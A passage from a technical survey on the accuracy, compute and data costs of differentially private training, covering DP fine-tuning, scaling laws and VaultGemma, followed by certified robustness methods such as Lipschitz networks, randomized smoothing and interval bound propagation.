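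A recent result from industry looks similar at first. Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, fine-tuned a code-completion model with 4 billion parameters on internal code from the software company JetBrains. They compared the private model with one fine-tuned in the ordinary way and with the model before any fine-tuning:

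| Measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Private fine-tuning | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the real code (ChrF++) | 69.3 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 92% |
| Rating by a language model | 0.676 | 0.753 | 0.730 | 70% |
| Longest run of matching lines | 0.532 | 0.643 | 0.613 | 73% |

On two of the three measures, private training lost more than a quarter of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning produced, as the last column shows. Grigorenko and colleagues describe the cost as minimal, and the private scores are close to the ordinary ones, but the model had already reached much of each score before fine-tuning.

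The guarantee was also very loose. At ε ≈ 30, it allows one record to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about ten trillion, so the formal limit means little, though the noise may still protect records in practice. The experiment also does not separate the effect of clipping and noise from the effect of training on less data. The private model saw only 80,000 examples, because its training stopped when the privacy budget ran out, while the ordinary model saw 8 million. Having less data is a consequence of the privacy budget, but an ordinary model fine-tuned on the same 80,000 examples would have shown how much of the gap between the two models it explains.

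Better methods may still reduce the accuracy loss. *DP-SelFT* (2026), for instance, restricts the noisy updates to selected layers and reports better results than existing methods at the same ε.

### Whether public data are public

The small accuracy losses in private fine-tuning depend on pretraining without privacy, usually on text or images collected from the web. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) questioned this practice in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*. People post things for a particular audience, and others post about them without asking. A model that memorizes a phone number from a web page can repeat it in a very different setting. Calling such a model private because its fine-tuning was private could mislead the public and discredit differential privacy.

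Google makes the same argument for VaultGemma. Private fine-tuning cannot remove what a model memorized earlier, and anyone who downloads the model's parameters can probe for it.

Tramèr and colleagues also doubted that the measured losses would carry over to sensitive data. ImageNet and MNLI resemble data already on the web, so pretraining prepares a model well for them, whereas hospital records may look different. The evidence is mixed. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (Berrada, De and colleagues, 2023) reports that privately fine-tuning pretrained models came within a few percentage points of the best non-private results on four datasets, two of them medical. But a classifier that sorts scans into a few categories may need less new information than a language model that has to state what a document contains.

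Their third point was that pretraining helps the largest models most, and users cannot run those models on their own devices. Users would have to send their data to a company that can, which might be a net loss for privacy.

One way around the first objection is to pretrain on data that contain nobody's information. In *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, Tang, Panda and colleagues (2023) pretrained on images generated by random processes. This raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 from 60.6% to 72.3%. But random images cannot teach a language model facts, so developers working with text must still choose between the full accuracy loss and extra compute of private pretraining and a guarantee that covers only the last stage of training.

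### The compute cost of a step

Besides needing more steps or larger batches, private training can make each step slower, by an amount that depends heavily on the software. *Towards Efficient and Scalable Training of Differentially Private Deep Learning* (Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben et al., 2024) found that ordinary training processed 2.6 to 8 times as many examples per second as the basic version of DP-SGD in Opacus, a widely used library. More efficient clipping methods roughly halved this slowdown.

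The best known of these methods is ghost clipping, which Li and colleagues extended to language models. It exploits the fact that clipping requires only the length of each example's gradient and not the gradient itself. Take a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters. For a single token, the gradient of that matrix is the product of two vectors: the input a, and the gradient b of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Its length is simply ‖a‖ × ‖b‖. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the software can find the length from 2,000 numbers instead of the million entries of the full gradient. For a sequence of several tokens, the squared length is

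Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ · aⱼ)(bᵢ · bⱼ)

where i and j run over the tokens. Once the software knows the lengths, it weights each example's loss by its clipping factor and computes the gradient of the weighted sum in the ordinary way. This saves a great deal of memory but takes a second backward pass through the network. The formula also covers every pair of tokens, so the saving shrinks as sequences get longer.

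*Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that avoids most of the second pass by reusing stored results from the first. On GPT-2, the method ran at 0.83 times the speed of ordinary training and used almost no extra memory.

Random sampling adds a smaller overhead because it makes the batch size vary from step to step, while the hardware works best with a fixed size. Google therefore filled small batches with blank sequences and trimmed batches that were too large. According to *VaultGemma*, the blanks made up less than 2% of a batch.

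The overhead is this low because the batches are so large. Google ran 2,048 chips that each processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per step, so a batch could hold up to 524,288 sequences. The expected batch was 517,989, which left about 1.2% of the places empty on average. The standard deviation of the batch size is roughly the square root of its expected value, here about 720, so the spare places covered almost nine standard deviations and a batch would practically never overflow. With an expected batch of 1,024, the standard deviation would be 32, and a margin of the same number of standard deviations would take up more than a fifth of the places.

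With good software, the overhead per step is perhaps 20%, which is small compared with the 26-fold difference in tokens between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 1B. Older software could require several times more compute per step, but developers can avoid this by using better software.

### Facts that the model fails to learn

Average scores can hide what private training makes worse. Ramesh and colleagues tested whether private fine-tuning makes language models state more falsehoods. They used GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters, because its training data are public and contain nothing from after 2020, so they could choose Wikipedia articles that the model could not have seen: 124 on AI products and related topics, and 231 on science. They mixed these with 20,000 other Wikipedia articles and used LoRA to fine-tune the model to write an article from its title.

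The results were scored with FactScore. A second language model splits each generated article into single claims and checks each one against the real article. The score is the percentage of claims that the real article supports.

| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
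| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on AI topics by 4.8 points, to 37.7. Private fine-tuning raised it by only 0.9 points, to 33.8, at ε = 16, and left it slightly below its starting point at ε = 8, perhaps by chance. On science topics, where GPT-J had already learned many of the underlying concepts, the private models gained a little over a third as much as the non-private model. The differences between the private and non-private models were statistically significant, except that one of the two tests, a topic-by-topic comparison, found no significant difference at ε = 16 on AI topics.

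Five computer science students saw the same pattern when they checked claims from 30 of the AI articles. In the half where both models had scored well, they judged 51% of the ordinary model's claims true, compared with 43% of the private model's at ε = 16. The real article supported 54% and 32%, respectively. The students often disagreed with the automatic judge about whether an article supported a claim, so the order of the FactScores is more trustworthy than their exact values.

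The private model at ε = 16 often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one, even though it got more facts wrong. Perplexity is a common measure of how well a language model predicts text, and lower values are better. The private model's training loss had also fallen steadily, so a developer who watched only these two measures would have concluded that private fine-tuning had not made the model worse.

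The private models retained what they had learned before. On 250 older articles from GPT-J's original training data, all versions scored between 29.5 and 30.6. The damage was confined to new information, which helps reconcile the study with the small losses on MNLI. Judging whether one sentence follows from another, as MNLI requires, mostly draws on what the model learned in pretraining, while describing a product launched in 2023 requires facts that only the private data contain. Large pretrained models therefore lose less on tasks like MNLI, but there is little reason to expect their size to help as much on tasks that depend on new facts.

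Ramesh and colleagues traced part of the problem to how private training spreads the model's predictions across more words at each point. On unfamiliar topics, some of the probability shifts to wrong words. The private models also repeated certain false claims. For example, both described a video game when asked about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google.

In a further experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts that each appeared between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times over the whole run. Differential privacy for single records allows a model to learn something that appears in 60 of them, so the failure comes from DP-SGD's noise. However, each pass contained only about 580 sentences, and with so little data, averaging does little to reduce the noise. The result should concern anyone with a small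 private dataset, but it is a poor guide to pretraining on trillions of tokens.

VaultGemma is a better test of pretraining, and it also does badly on facts. On the science articles its FactScore was 39.5, about 11 points below both Gemma 3 1B (50.4) and Gemma 2 2B (50.3). GPT-2 scored nearly the same as VaultGemma, 39.1, although OpenAI released it before any of those articles existed. On AI topics VaultGemma scored 43.2, well above GPT-2's 27.7 but 6 to 9 points below the two Gemma models.

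### Groups that lose more

Private training can also reduce accuracy more for some groups of people than for others. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov trained classifiers to recognise gender from photographs in which dark-skinned faces were rare. The ordinary model was already less accurate on those faces, and private training widened the gap. They found similar effects in other image tasks and in text.

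Clipping and noise in DP-SGD both make it harder for a model to learn from rare groups. Examples from a rare group tend to have long gradients, because the model fits them poorly, and clipping shortens long gradients the most. The noise is the same size however small the group is, so it obscures a rare group's contribution more. If a group supplies 1% of a batch, its clipped gradients can add at most 0.01 times the clipping length to the average gradient, while the whole batch can add up to the full clipping length.

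Pretraining also seems to limit differences in performance between demographic groups. Berrada and colleagues' private medical classifiers showed no larger differences than non-private ones did. The private models started with features that already worked for most patients, so they had less to learn from the few examples of each group. Groups that are also rare in the pretraining data may not benefit.

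## How the cost of privacy changes with model size, data and compute

Each of these losses was measured on one model, trained on one dataset with one amount of compute. A scaling law for private training estimates how the loss changes as the model, dataset or compute grows. McKenna and colleagues at Google fitted one for language models in 2025.

### Fitting a law for private training

Testing every combination of ε, dataset size, batch size and model size would take far too much compute, especially since private training needs very large batches. McKenna and colleagues instead separated training from privacy accounting. How well a model learns depends mostly on the noise-batch ratio (the standard deviation of the noise on the average gradient), and ε can be calculated from a run's settings. They could therefore train models at many noise-batch ratios and calculate afterwards which values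 of ε, dataset size and batch size would give each ratio.

An earlier study of image classifiers used the same separation to save compute. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles needed batches of 16,384 images for their private ImageNet model, and a single search for good settings took four days on 32 GPUs. They searched with batches of 128 instead and reduced the noise in proportion, which kept the noise on the average gradient the same. These trial runs gave no useful privacy, but they behaved much like the private run and used 128 times less compute.

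McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. BERT learns by masked language modelling, predicting hidden tokens from the text on both sides of them. Every run used batches of 1,024 sequences, each 512 tokens long, for up to 128,000 steps. The team tried 18 noise-batch ratios, each half the previous one, from 2^-6 (about 0.016) to 2^-23 (about 0.00000012), and also trained without noise. At each noise level they tried three learning rates, which set the size of each update. They recorded the loss every 100 steps.

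The researchers used these readings to build a function that gives the loss for any model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio within the tested range. They smoothed the readings, interpolated between them, and extended each curve past 128,000 steps with a simple formula in which the loss falls towards a minimum. A single formula covering all three variables fitted less well. When they added a noise term to Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, its predictions were inaccurate at high noise, because the loss rises along an S-shaped curve as noise increases and the effect of noise depends on model size.

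To use the function, a developer chooses a compute budget, an ε and a number of people whose data are available. A program then lists the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that would use up the budget. With 10^19 FLOPs, for example, one could train:

- 335 million parameters for 7,500 steps with batches of 1,295 sequences,
- 41 million parameters for 5,000 steps with batches of 15,879, or
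- 4.5 million parameters for 2,500 steps with batches of 283,061.

For each combination, accounting software calculates the noise-batch ratio that the chosen ε requires, and the fitted function gives the loss. The combination with the lowest loss is the compute-optimal configuration.

### Limits of the design

The law describes one family of models, one dataset and one optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates). Most current language models predict the next token instead of hidden tokens, so the law's exact numbers may not apply to them. The losses in the two tasks are also not comparable.

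The law also assumes that a batch of 1,024 behaves like a much larger one with the same noise-batch ratio. When McKenna and colleagues tested this at a ratio of 2^-15, their smallest model unexpectedly reached a loss of 3.59 with batches of 128 but only 4.06 with batches of 8,192. Sander and colleagues had seen a similar effect on ImageNet and suspected that the randomness of small batches helps training, but McKenna and colleagues had no good explanation. The curves for batches of 2,048 and 8,192 were close together, so 1,024 is probably a tolerable substitute for the larger sizes, though the losses the law predicts for them may still be somewhat too low.

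The results are also less reliable when data are repeated, because the experiments took slightly less than one pass through the dataset, while many of the recommended configurations would take many. With 100 million people and ε = 1, the best configuration draws about 13 billion examples, or roughly 130 from each person. McKenna and colleagues therefore interpret their results as describing a fixed number of people who can each supply unlimited new text. A developer with one short text per person would probably get worse results.

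Training runs with the same (ε, δ) guarantee can still differ in how well they protect against a particular attack, because an (ε, δ) pair is only one point on the curve that describes a run's privacy. With ε fixed at 8, McKenna and colleagues varied the batch size and found large differences in how well an attacker could tell whether a record had been in the training data. Some batch sizes gave much less exposure to this attack at nearly the same loss.

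### Smaller models and many more tokens

Without privacy, the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives a model with roughly 10^10 parameters for a budget of 10^22 FLOPs. McKenna and colleagues found that the optimal private model at that budget has about 10^8 parameters, a hundred times fewer, but elsewhere in the paper they say that private models should be 10 to 50 times smaller than the rule predicts.

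The two statements are compatible. At fixed compute, a model that is k times smaller can train on k times as many tokens, so the number of tokens per parameter rises by a factor of k². For ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found that good ratios typically lie between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter. Compared with a ratio of 20, these make the model about 7 to 70 times smaller, which the paper gives as roughly 10 to 50. But the best ratio rises with compute. With a budget of 10^22 FLOPs, a model with 10^8 parameters trains on about 170,000 tokens per parameter, which is above the typical range. This is the smallest model whose loss is within 1% of the best, so a somewhat larger one would do about as well.

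Not all of this difference is due to privacy. When McKenna and colleagues trained without noise, the best model size and number of tokens grew in about equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found, but the best number of tokens per parameter was higher than 20. They attribute this to their batch of 1,024 sequences, which is inefficiently large for ordinary training. Developers of ordinary models also often choose to exceed 20 tokens per parameter for reasons unrelated to privacy.

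Private training favours small models because most of the extra tokens go into larger batches, which reduce the effect of the noise, and because training adds less total noise to a smaller model. At small compute budgets, the best configuration depends little on ε. As the budget grows, a looser guarantee (larger ε) allows a larger model with smaller batches and more steps.

Ignoring these rules can waste a lot of compute. With data from 10 million people, a well-chosen configuration matched the best of the three baselines listed above with a fifth of the compute. Compared with the first baseline, whose 335 million parameters are close to what the ordinary rule recommends, the saving exceeded a factor of 100. These savings are relative to other private runs, so they do not measure the overhead of privacy. But a researcher who added clipping and noise to an ordinary model's settings and reported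 the result would have exaggerated that overhead by the same factor.

Later work confirms how much batch size matters. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026) compared optimizers at a fixed number of tokens or passes through the data. Privacy raised the best batch size by a factor of 15 to 300, and the best optimizer depended on the batch size. McKenna and colleagues used only Adam, so a better optimizer might shift their optimal settings. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) adds that the noise in each step is not enough to identify the best batch size. If the number of passes is fixed, doubling the batch halves the number of steps, which may leave the model too few to learn.

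### Where more compute stops helping

In ordinary training, more compute keeps lowering the loss even at very large scales, but in private training the loss levels off at what McKenna and colleagues call the critical compute budget. Beyond that budget, extra compute barely lowers the loss unless the developer also collects data from more people or accepts a larger ε.

For 100 million people and ε = 1, the paper's main text gives a critical budget of about 10^20 FLOPs and a best model size of 114 million parameters. A table in its appendix gives 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs and 130 million parameters. The budgets may differ because the lower one marks where the curve starts to bend and the higher one marks where it is nearly flat. The table below uses the appendix figures, which cover 20 combinations of number of people and ε. Each cell gives the loss at the critical budget, with the budget in FLOPs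 in brackets.

| People | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 (1.3 × 10^16) | 6.65 (1.1 × 10^17) | 5.60 (2.0 × 10^18) | 4.63 (7.5 × 10^18) |
| 1 million | 5.89 (2.8 × 10^17) | 4.62 (8.8 × 10^18) | 3.61 (3.3 × 10^19) | 2.82 (3.2 × 10^20) |
| 10 million | 3.73 (3.8 × 10^19) | 2.81 (3.8 × 10^20) | 2.15 (2.0 × 10^21) | 1.66 (4.4 × 10^22) |
| 100 million | 2.26 (5.2 × 10^21) | 1.66 (4.4 × 10^22) | 1.32 (1.0 × 10^23) | 1.23 (1.0 × 10^23) |
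| 1 billion | 1.36 (8.5 × 10^22) | 1.23 (1.0 × 10^23) | 1.22 (1.0 × 10^23) | 1.20 (1.2 × 10^23) |

Strict privacy raises the loss much more on a small dataset than on a very large one. With a million people, moving from ε = 64 to ε = 1 raises the best achievable loss from 2.82 to 5.89. With a billion people, the same change raises it only from 1.20 to 1.36. The losses near the bottom right barely differ, though this may partly reflect the limited range of models and noise levels in the experiments.

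Because the loss levels off, private training has no single compute multiplier. With data from 10 million people and ε = 4, the loss stops falling at about 2.81. A private model can therefore match an ordinary model with a loss of 3 if it gets enough extra compute, but it can't match one with a loss of 2.5 however much compute it gets. With data from 100 million people, a private model can reach 2.5 with enough compute.

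### Why the loss levels off

A formula from Sander and colleagues explains most of this behaviour. Let n be the number of records, B the batch size, T the number of steps and σ the noise multiplier. They define a signal-to-noise ratio for a single record over the whole run,

η = (B/n) × √T / (√2 × σ)

and show that, as long as σ is above about 2,

ε ≈ η² + 2η√ln(1/δ)

A fixed ε and δ therefore fix η. Rearranging the definition gives the noise-batch ratio:

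σ/B ≈ √(T/2) / (nη)

The batch size does not appear on the right-hand side. In this regime, a developer who doubles the batch must also double σ, which leaves the noise on the average gradient unchanged. Larger batches help only while σ is below about 2. Below that value, ε rises steeply as σ falls, which Sander and colleagues call a privacy wall, so a developer can make the batch much larger with only a small increase in σ.

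Once larger batches stop helping, the developer can spend extra compute on more steps or a larger model. More steps raise the noise in every step, because T is in the numerator, and a larger model has more parameters, so the noise affects more of them. Both may still help for a while, but with diminishing returns. Only increasing n or η lowers the noise without changing the number of steps.

The formula also implies that raising ε can substitute for adding people, because n and η appear only as a product. At the δ that McKenna and colleagues used, 10^-8, raising ε from 4 to 64 multiplies η by about 10.8, which should have nearly the same effect as ten times as many people. In the table, 10 million people at ε = 64 and 100 million people at ε = 4 both give a loss of 1.66 at the same critical budget. Raising ε from 1 to 16 multiplies η by about 13.7, and accordingly helps slightly more than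 a tenfold increase in people. The table's agreement with the formula is not independent confirmation, because McKenna and colleagues calculated the noise from the same theory of privacy accounting.

The two routes have very different effects on the privacy guarantee. At ε = 4, one person's data can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 55. At ε = 64, the factor is about 6 × 10^27, which offers no meaningful formal protection. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, raising ε also helps less and less unless compute or data grow with it.

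### Width and the use of small test models

McKenna and colleagues trained no model above 778 million parameters. Researchers who want to train larger models usually tune their settings on a small one first. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) showed in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* why this can fail in private training. In ordinary training, known rules let researchers reuse the best learning rate from a narrow network on a wide one by keeping the effect of each update constant.

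In private training, noise may make up most of an update, and its share grows with the layer's width. Wang and colleagues measured the size of a layer's update, which is a matrix, by the most it can stretch any input. Measured this way, the noise grows with the square root of the width, while the clipped gradient stays about the same size. If the learning rate keeps the size of the whole update constant, a layer four times as wide receives only half as much signal. Changing the learning rate can't fix this, because it scales signal and noise equally. A narrow network has to train with twice the noise-batch ratio to imitate one four times as wide. Wang and colleagues used such corrections to transfer learning rates from small to large models, including versions of GPT-2.

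Their result also suggests that noise harms large models less than the total length of the noise vector implies. Making every layer four times as wide gives about 16 times as many parameters, which quadruples the length of the noise vector but only doubles the noise by Wang and colleagues' measure. To keep the signal's share constant at the same ε and number of steps, a developer would then need about twice as many people rather than four times as many. But this condition covers only width, and it keeps training stable without ensuring that the larger model is worth its compute. In the appendix to McKenna and colleagues' paper, the best model at ε = 1 grows from 17 million to 130 million parameters as the number of people rises from 10 million to 100 million, so the number of people has to grow slightly faster than the model.

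### What VaultGemma's compute could have bought

VaultGemma illustrates these rules in a model that a company trained. It has a billion parameters and trained on about 53 trillion tokens, so its published settings imply a training compute of 6 × 10^9 × 5.3 × 10^13 ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, more than half of what Chinchilla used. Under the usual rule for non-private training, 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model of about 50 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens.

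VaultGemma is therefore about 50 times smaller than the ordinary rule would make it. It was trained on about 53,000 tokens per parameter, well inside the range that McKenna and colleagues recommend. An ordinary model trained with the same compute would have about 50 billion parameters and would beat VaultGemma by far more than Gemma 3 1B does. But the factor of 50 is a ratio of model sizes, so it doesn't show how much compute a private model would need to match the larger one, or whether any amount would be enough.

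Google used a revised version of the scaling law to plan the run. According to *VaultGemma*, the team made three changes:

- Instead of trying three learning rates and keeping the best, they trained each configuration at seven, fitted a parabola to the final losses, and took its lowest point as the best learning rate.
- They replaced the readings taken during one long run with the final losses of five runs of different lengths. The old readings had made short training runs look worse than they are.
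- They fitted a curve to those five losses, used it to generate a dense grid of predicted losses, and built the final law from that grid.

VaultGemma's predicted training loss was within 1% of the actual value. This is good evidence that developers can plan a private training run in advance, though it is only one test. The scaling law predicts only the private model's own loss, not its benchmark scores or the gap between it and a non-private model.

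### People as the scarce resource

The number of people in the data is the scarce resource in private training, at least when the guarantee is meant to protect people, because a company can buy more chips but cannot easily find ten times as many users. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10^23 FLOPs. This extrapolates past the largest model they trained, and in their appendix they recommend only 330 million parameters for a billion people at that budget. They also cite an ordinary scaling law, under which similar compute would be used to train a model of about 20 billion parameters on 2 billion examples.

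Google avoided the shortage in training VaultGemma by protecting sequences instead of people. The model's 13 trillion training tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, more than the number of people alive. With this many records, ε = 2 and 100,000 steps, the formula above gives a lowest possible noise-batch ratio of about 0.09 millionths. VaultGemma's ratio was 1.2 millionths, about 14 times as high. Larger batches could have lowered this ratio a great deal, but compute was the binding constraint, because reaching the minimum would have taken batches about 45 times as large and therefore about 45 times the compute.

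The opposite holds if each person counts as one record. With 100 million people and ε = 1, VaultGemma's compute would be about 60 times the critical budget in the appendix of McKenna and colleagues. Nearly all of that compute would be wasted if their law applies to this kind of model.

More data can improve accuracy and privacy together, even without more compute. Sander and colleagues trained the same network on different fractions of CIFAR-10, keeping the noise, batch size and number of steps fixed. The network reached 59.9% accuracy at ε = 150 with 5,000 images, 71.1% at ε = 13.7 with 25,000, and 74.0% at ε = 7.1 with all 50,000. On ImageNet, doubling the number of images from 600,000 to 1.2 million raised accuracy by 1.3 points and roughly halved ε, to 8. But the extra images came from the same distribution as the old ones. New users who write in other languages or about other subjects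 also bring rare kinds of examples, and by Feldman's argument a private model would still lose accuracy on those.

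## Certified robustness: three methods and the source of their costs

Certified robustness concerns changes to a model's input rather than to its training data. Most of the research is on image classifiers, because an attacker can often make one fail by changing an image too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows how fragile an ordinary network can be. On one CIFAR-10 image, the network's highest class score is 10.2 above the next highest, but moving the image a distance of 0.07 in a well-chosen direction eliminates that lead. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this is the same distance as changing each of the image's 3,072 values by about a third of a brightness step on the usual 255-step scale.

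Many proposed defences stopped every known attack and then failed against a stronger one. A certificate also rules out attacks that nobody has tried yet.

### What a certificate proves

A classifier is robust at an input x for a radius ε if it gives the same answer for every input within distance ε of x. A certificate proves this for a particular radius, called the certified radius. The nearest input with a different answer may be much farther away.

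Certified robust accuracy (CRA) is the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. At radius zero it equals clean accuracy, and it cannot rise as the radius grows.

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a certificate guarantees that it makes the same mistake on all nearby images. CRA therefore counts only correct predictions. A classifier that gave every image the same label would have an unlimited certified radius, but its CRA would be only 10% on a test with ten equally common classes.

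The radius also depends on how one measures distance. The l2 norm is the length of the change, treated as a vector. The l∞ (l-infinity) norm is the largest change to any single value. An l2 radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

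A CRA under one norm can't be compared directly with a CRA under the other, because neither norm's set of allowed changes contains the other's. On CIFAR-10, common radii are 108/255 for l2 and 2/255 for l∞. The l2 limit allows a single input value to change by 108/255, which the l∞ limit forbids. The l∞ limit allows all 3,072 values to change by 2/255 each, which gives an l2 length of about 111/255, just over the l2 limit.

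### Lipschitz-bounded networks

One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the network's outputs can change. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs,

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

so moving the input by some distance moves the vector of class scores by at most L times that distance. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) derives the certified l2 radius from these two numbers:

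radius = margin / (√2 × L)

The √2 comes from the worst case, in which the highest score falls while the second highest rises by the same amount. If the score vector moves a distance of 1, each of the two scores can change by 1/√2, which shrinks the gap between them by √2.

With a margin of 0.5 and a Lipschitz constant of 1, the radius is about 0.35. This is enough to certify the prediction at 72/255 (0.28) but not at 108/255 (0.42), which would require a margin of 0.6. The calculation uses only the network's output scores, so certification takes one forward pass, the same as an ordinary prediction.

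An ordinary network usually has a Lipschitz constant too, but nobody knows its exact value. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, which can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. Such errors multiply over dozens of layers, and the certified radius becomes too small to be useful.

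Researchers therefore build networks from layers whose constant is at most 1, often using orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. For a stack of such matrices the product of the constants is exact. Keeping the matrices orthogonal makes training more expensive. Brau and colleagues describe three approaches:

- Adding a penalty to the loss for matrices that are not orthogonal. This is simple but enforces the limit only approximately.
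- Training unconstrained parameters and converting them into suitable matrices. Training has to repeat the conversion in every layer at every step, although a developer can often store the result once training ends.
- Using an optimizer that moves only from one orthogonal matrix to another, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) do in *LipNeXt*.

The limit on L would not reduce accuracy by itself. Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant brings the constant down to 1 and leaves every prediction the same, but it also shrinks the margins. The accuracy loss comes from training the network to have large margins and a small constant at once. A common loss function subtracts √2 × L × ε from the score of the correct class, so a correct prediction lowers the loss only slightly until its margin is large enough to certify radius ε. If two images of different classes are a distance of 1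 apart, their certified radii can add up to at most 1. Training for larger radii therefore tends to lower clean accuracy.

The available building blocks restrict the network further. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A plain stack of ReLU layers with constants of at most 1 cannot compute even the absolute value of a number. As remedies, Brau and colleagues report an activation that sorts its inputs and connections that add a layer's input to its output. Networks of either type can approximate any single-output function with a constant of 1, but nobody has proved this for classifiers with many class scores.

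Standard attention layers, which most current language models use, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply parts of the input by one another. Researchers have built substitutes, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built around attention) with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks, an older type of image model. A developer who needs such certificates may have to give up the architecture that otherwise works best.

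### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method, randomized smoothing, builds a new classifier from any base classifier, without restricting the network. To classify an image, the new classifier makes many copies of it, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs the base classifier on each one, and returns the most frequent answer.

Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The certified l2 radius is

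R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.64.

The proof uses the worst base classifier that would produce these shares, which for two classes has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the image towards that boundary by 0.64, or 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, lowers the winner's share from 90% to exactly 50%. Every other base classifier with the same shares does at least as well. The formula cannot be improved, because any larger change would flip the vote of some base classifier with these shares.

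No one can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from samples. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. They set p_B to one minus that limit. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the limit is about 0.897 and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.63.

Sampling matters more when the vote is nearly unanimous. Even if all n copies agree, the limit for p_A is only 0.001^(1/n), and the radius cannot exceed

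σ × Φ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n))

For 100,000 copies this is about 3.8σ. With 100 copies it would be 1.5σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million.

Most of the extra computation therefore happens when the model is used. On 2019 hardware, one certificate took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take about 64 days on one processor, and Cohen and colleagues certified a sample of 500. A prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close to call. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

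Smoothing also lowers accuracy, because the base classifier has to recognise images through heavy noise. An ImageNet image of the usual size has about 150,000 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a total length of about 194, while the certified radius can be at most 1.9. Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, but clean accuracy on ImageNet still fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. Less noise preserves more detail but lowers the largest radius the method can certify.

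In return, smoothing works with a base classifier of any size or design. But its certificates are probabilistic, and with the settings above, each has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Hu and colleagues consider that too high for security-critical uses. Lowering it takes more samples.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation tracks everything that the network could compute for any allowed change to the input. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, is the basis of the leading training methods for l∞ certificates. The allowed inputs form a box, with each pixel value anywhere within ε of its original. The method passes this box through the network one layer at a time. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b, then, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out, the centre μ and half-width r of the box become

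μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. For ReLU, the method simply applies the function to both ends of each interval. After the last layer, every class score has a lowest and a highest possible value. If the lowest value for the predicted class is above the highest value for every other class, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

Interval propagation takes about as much work as two forward passes, but the intervals can be much too wide. Suppose an input lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two neurons each copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval propagation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it allows one copy to be at its highest while the other is at its lowest. These errors grow from layer to layer, and in an ordinary deep network the final intervals are usually too wide to prove anything.

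Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues dealt with this in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) by training the network on the bounds themselves. For each training example, they calculated the loss from the worst scores that the intervals allow. This loss is always at least as high as the loss from the worst real attack, so lowering it also limits what an attacker can achieve. Over the course of training, the network's intervals become tight.

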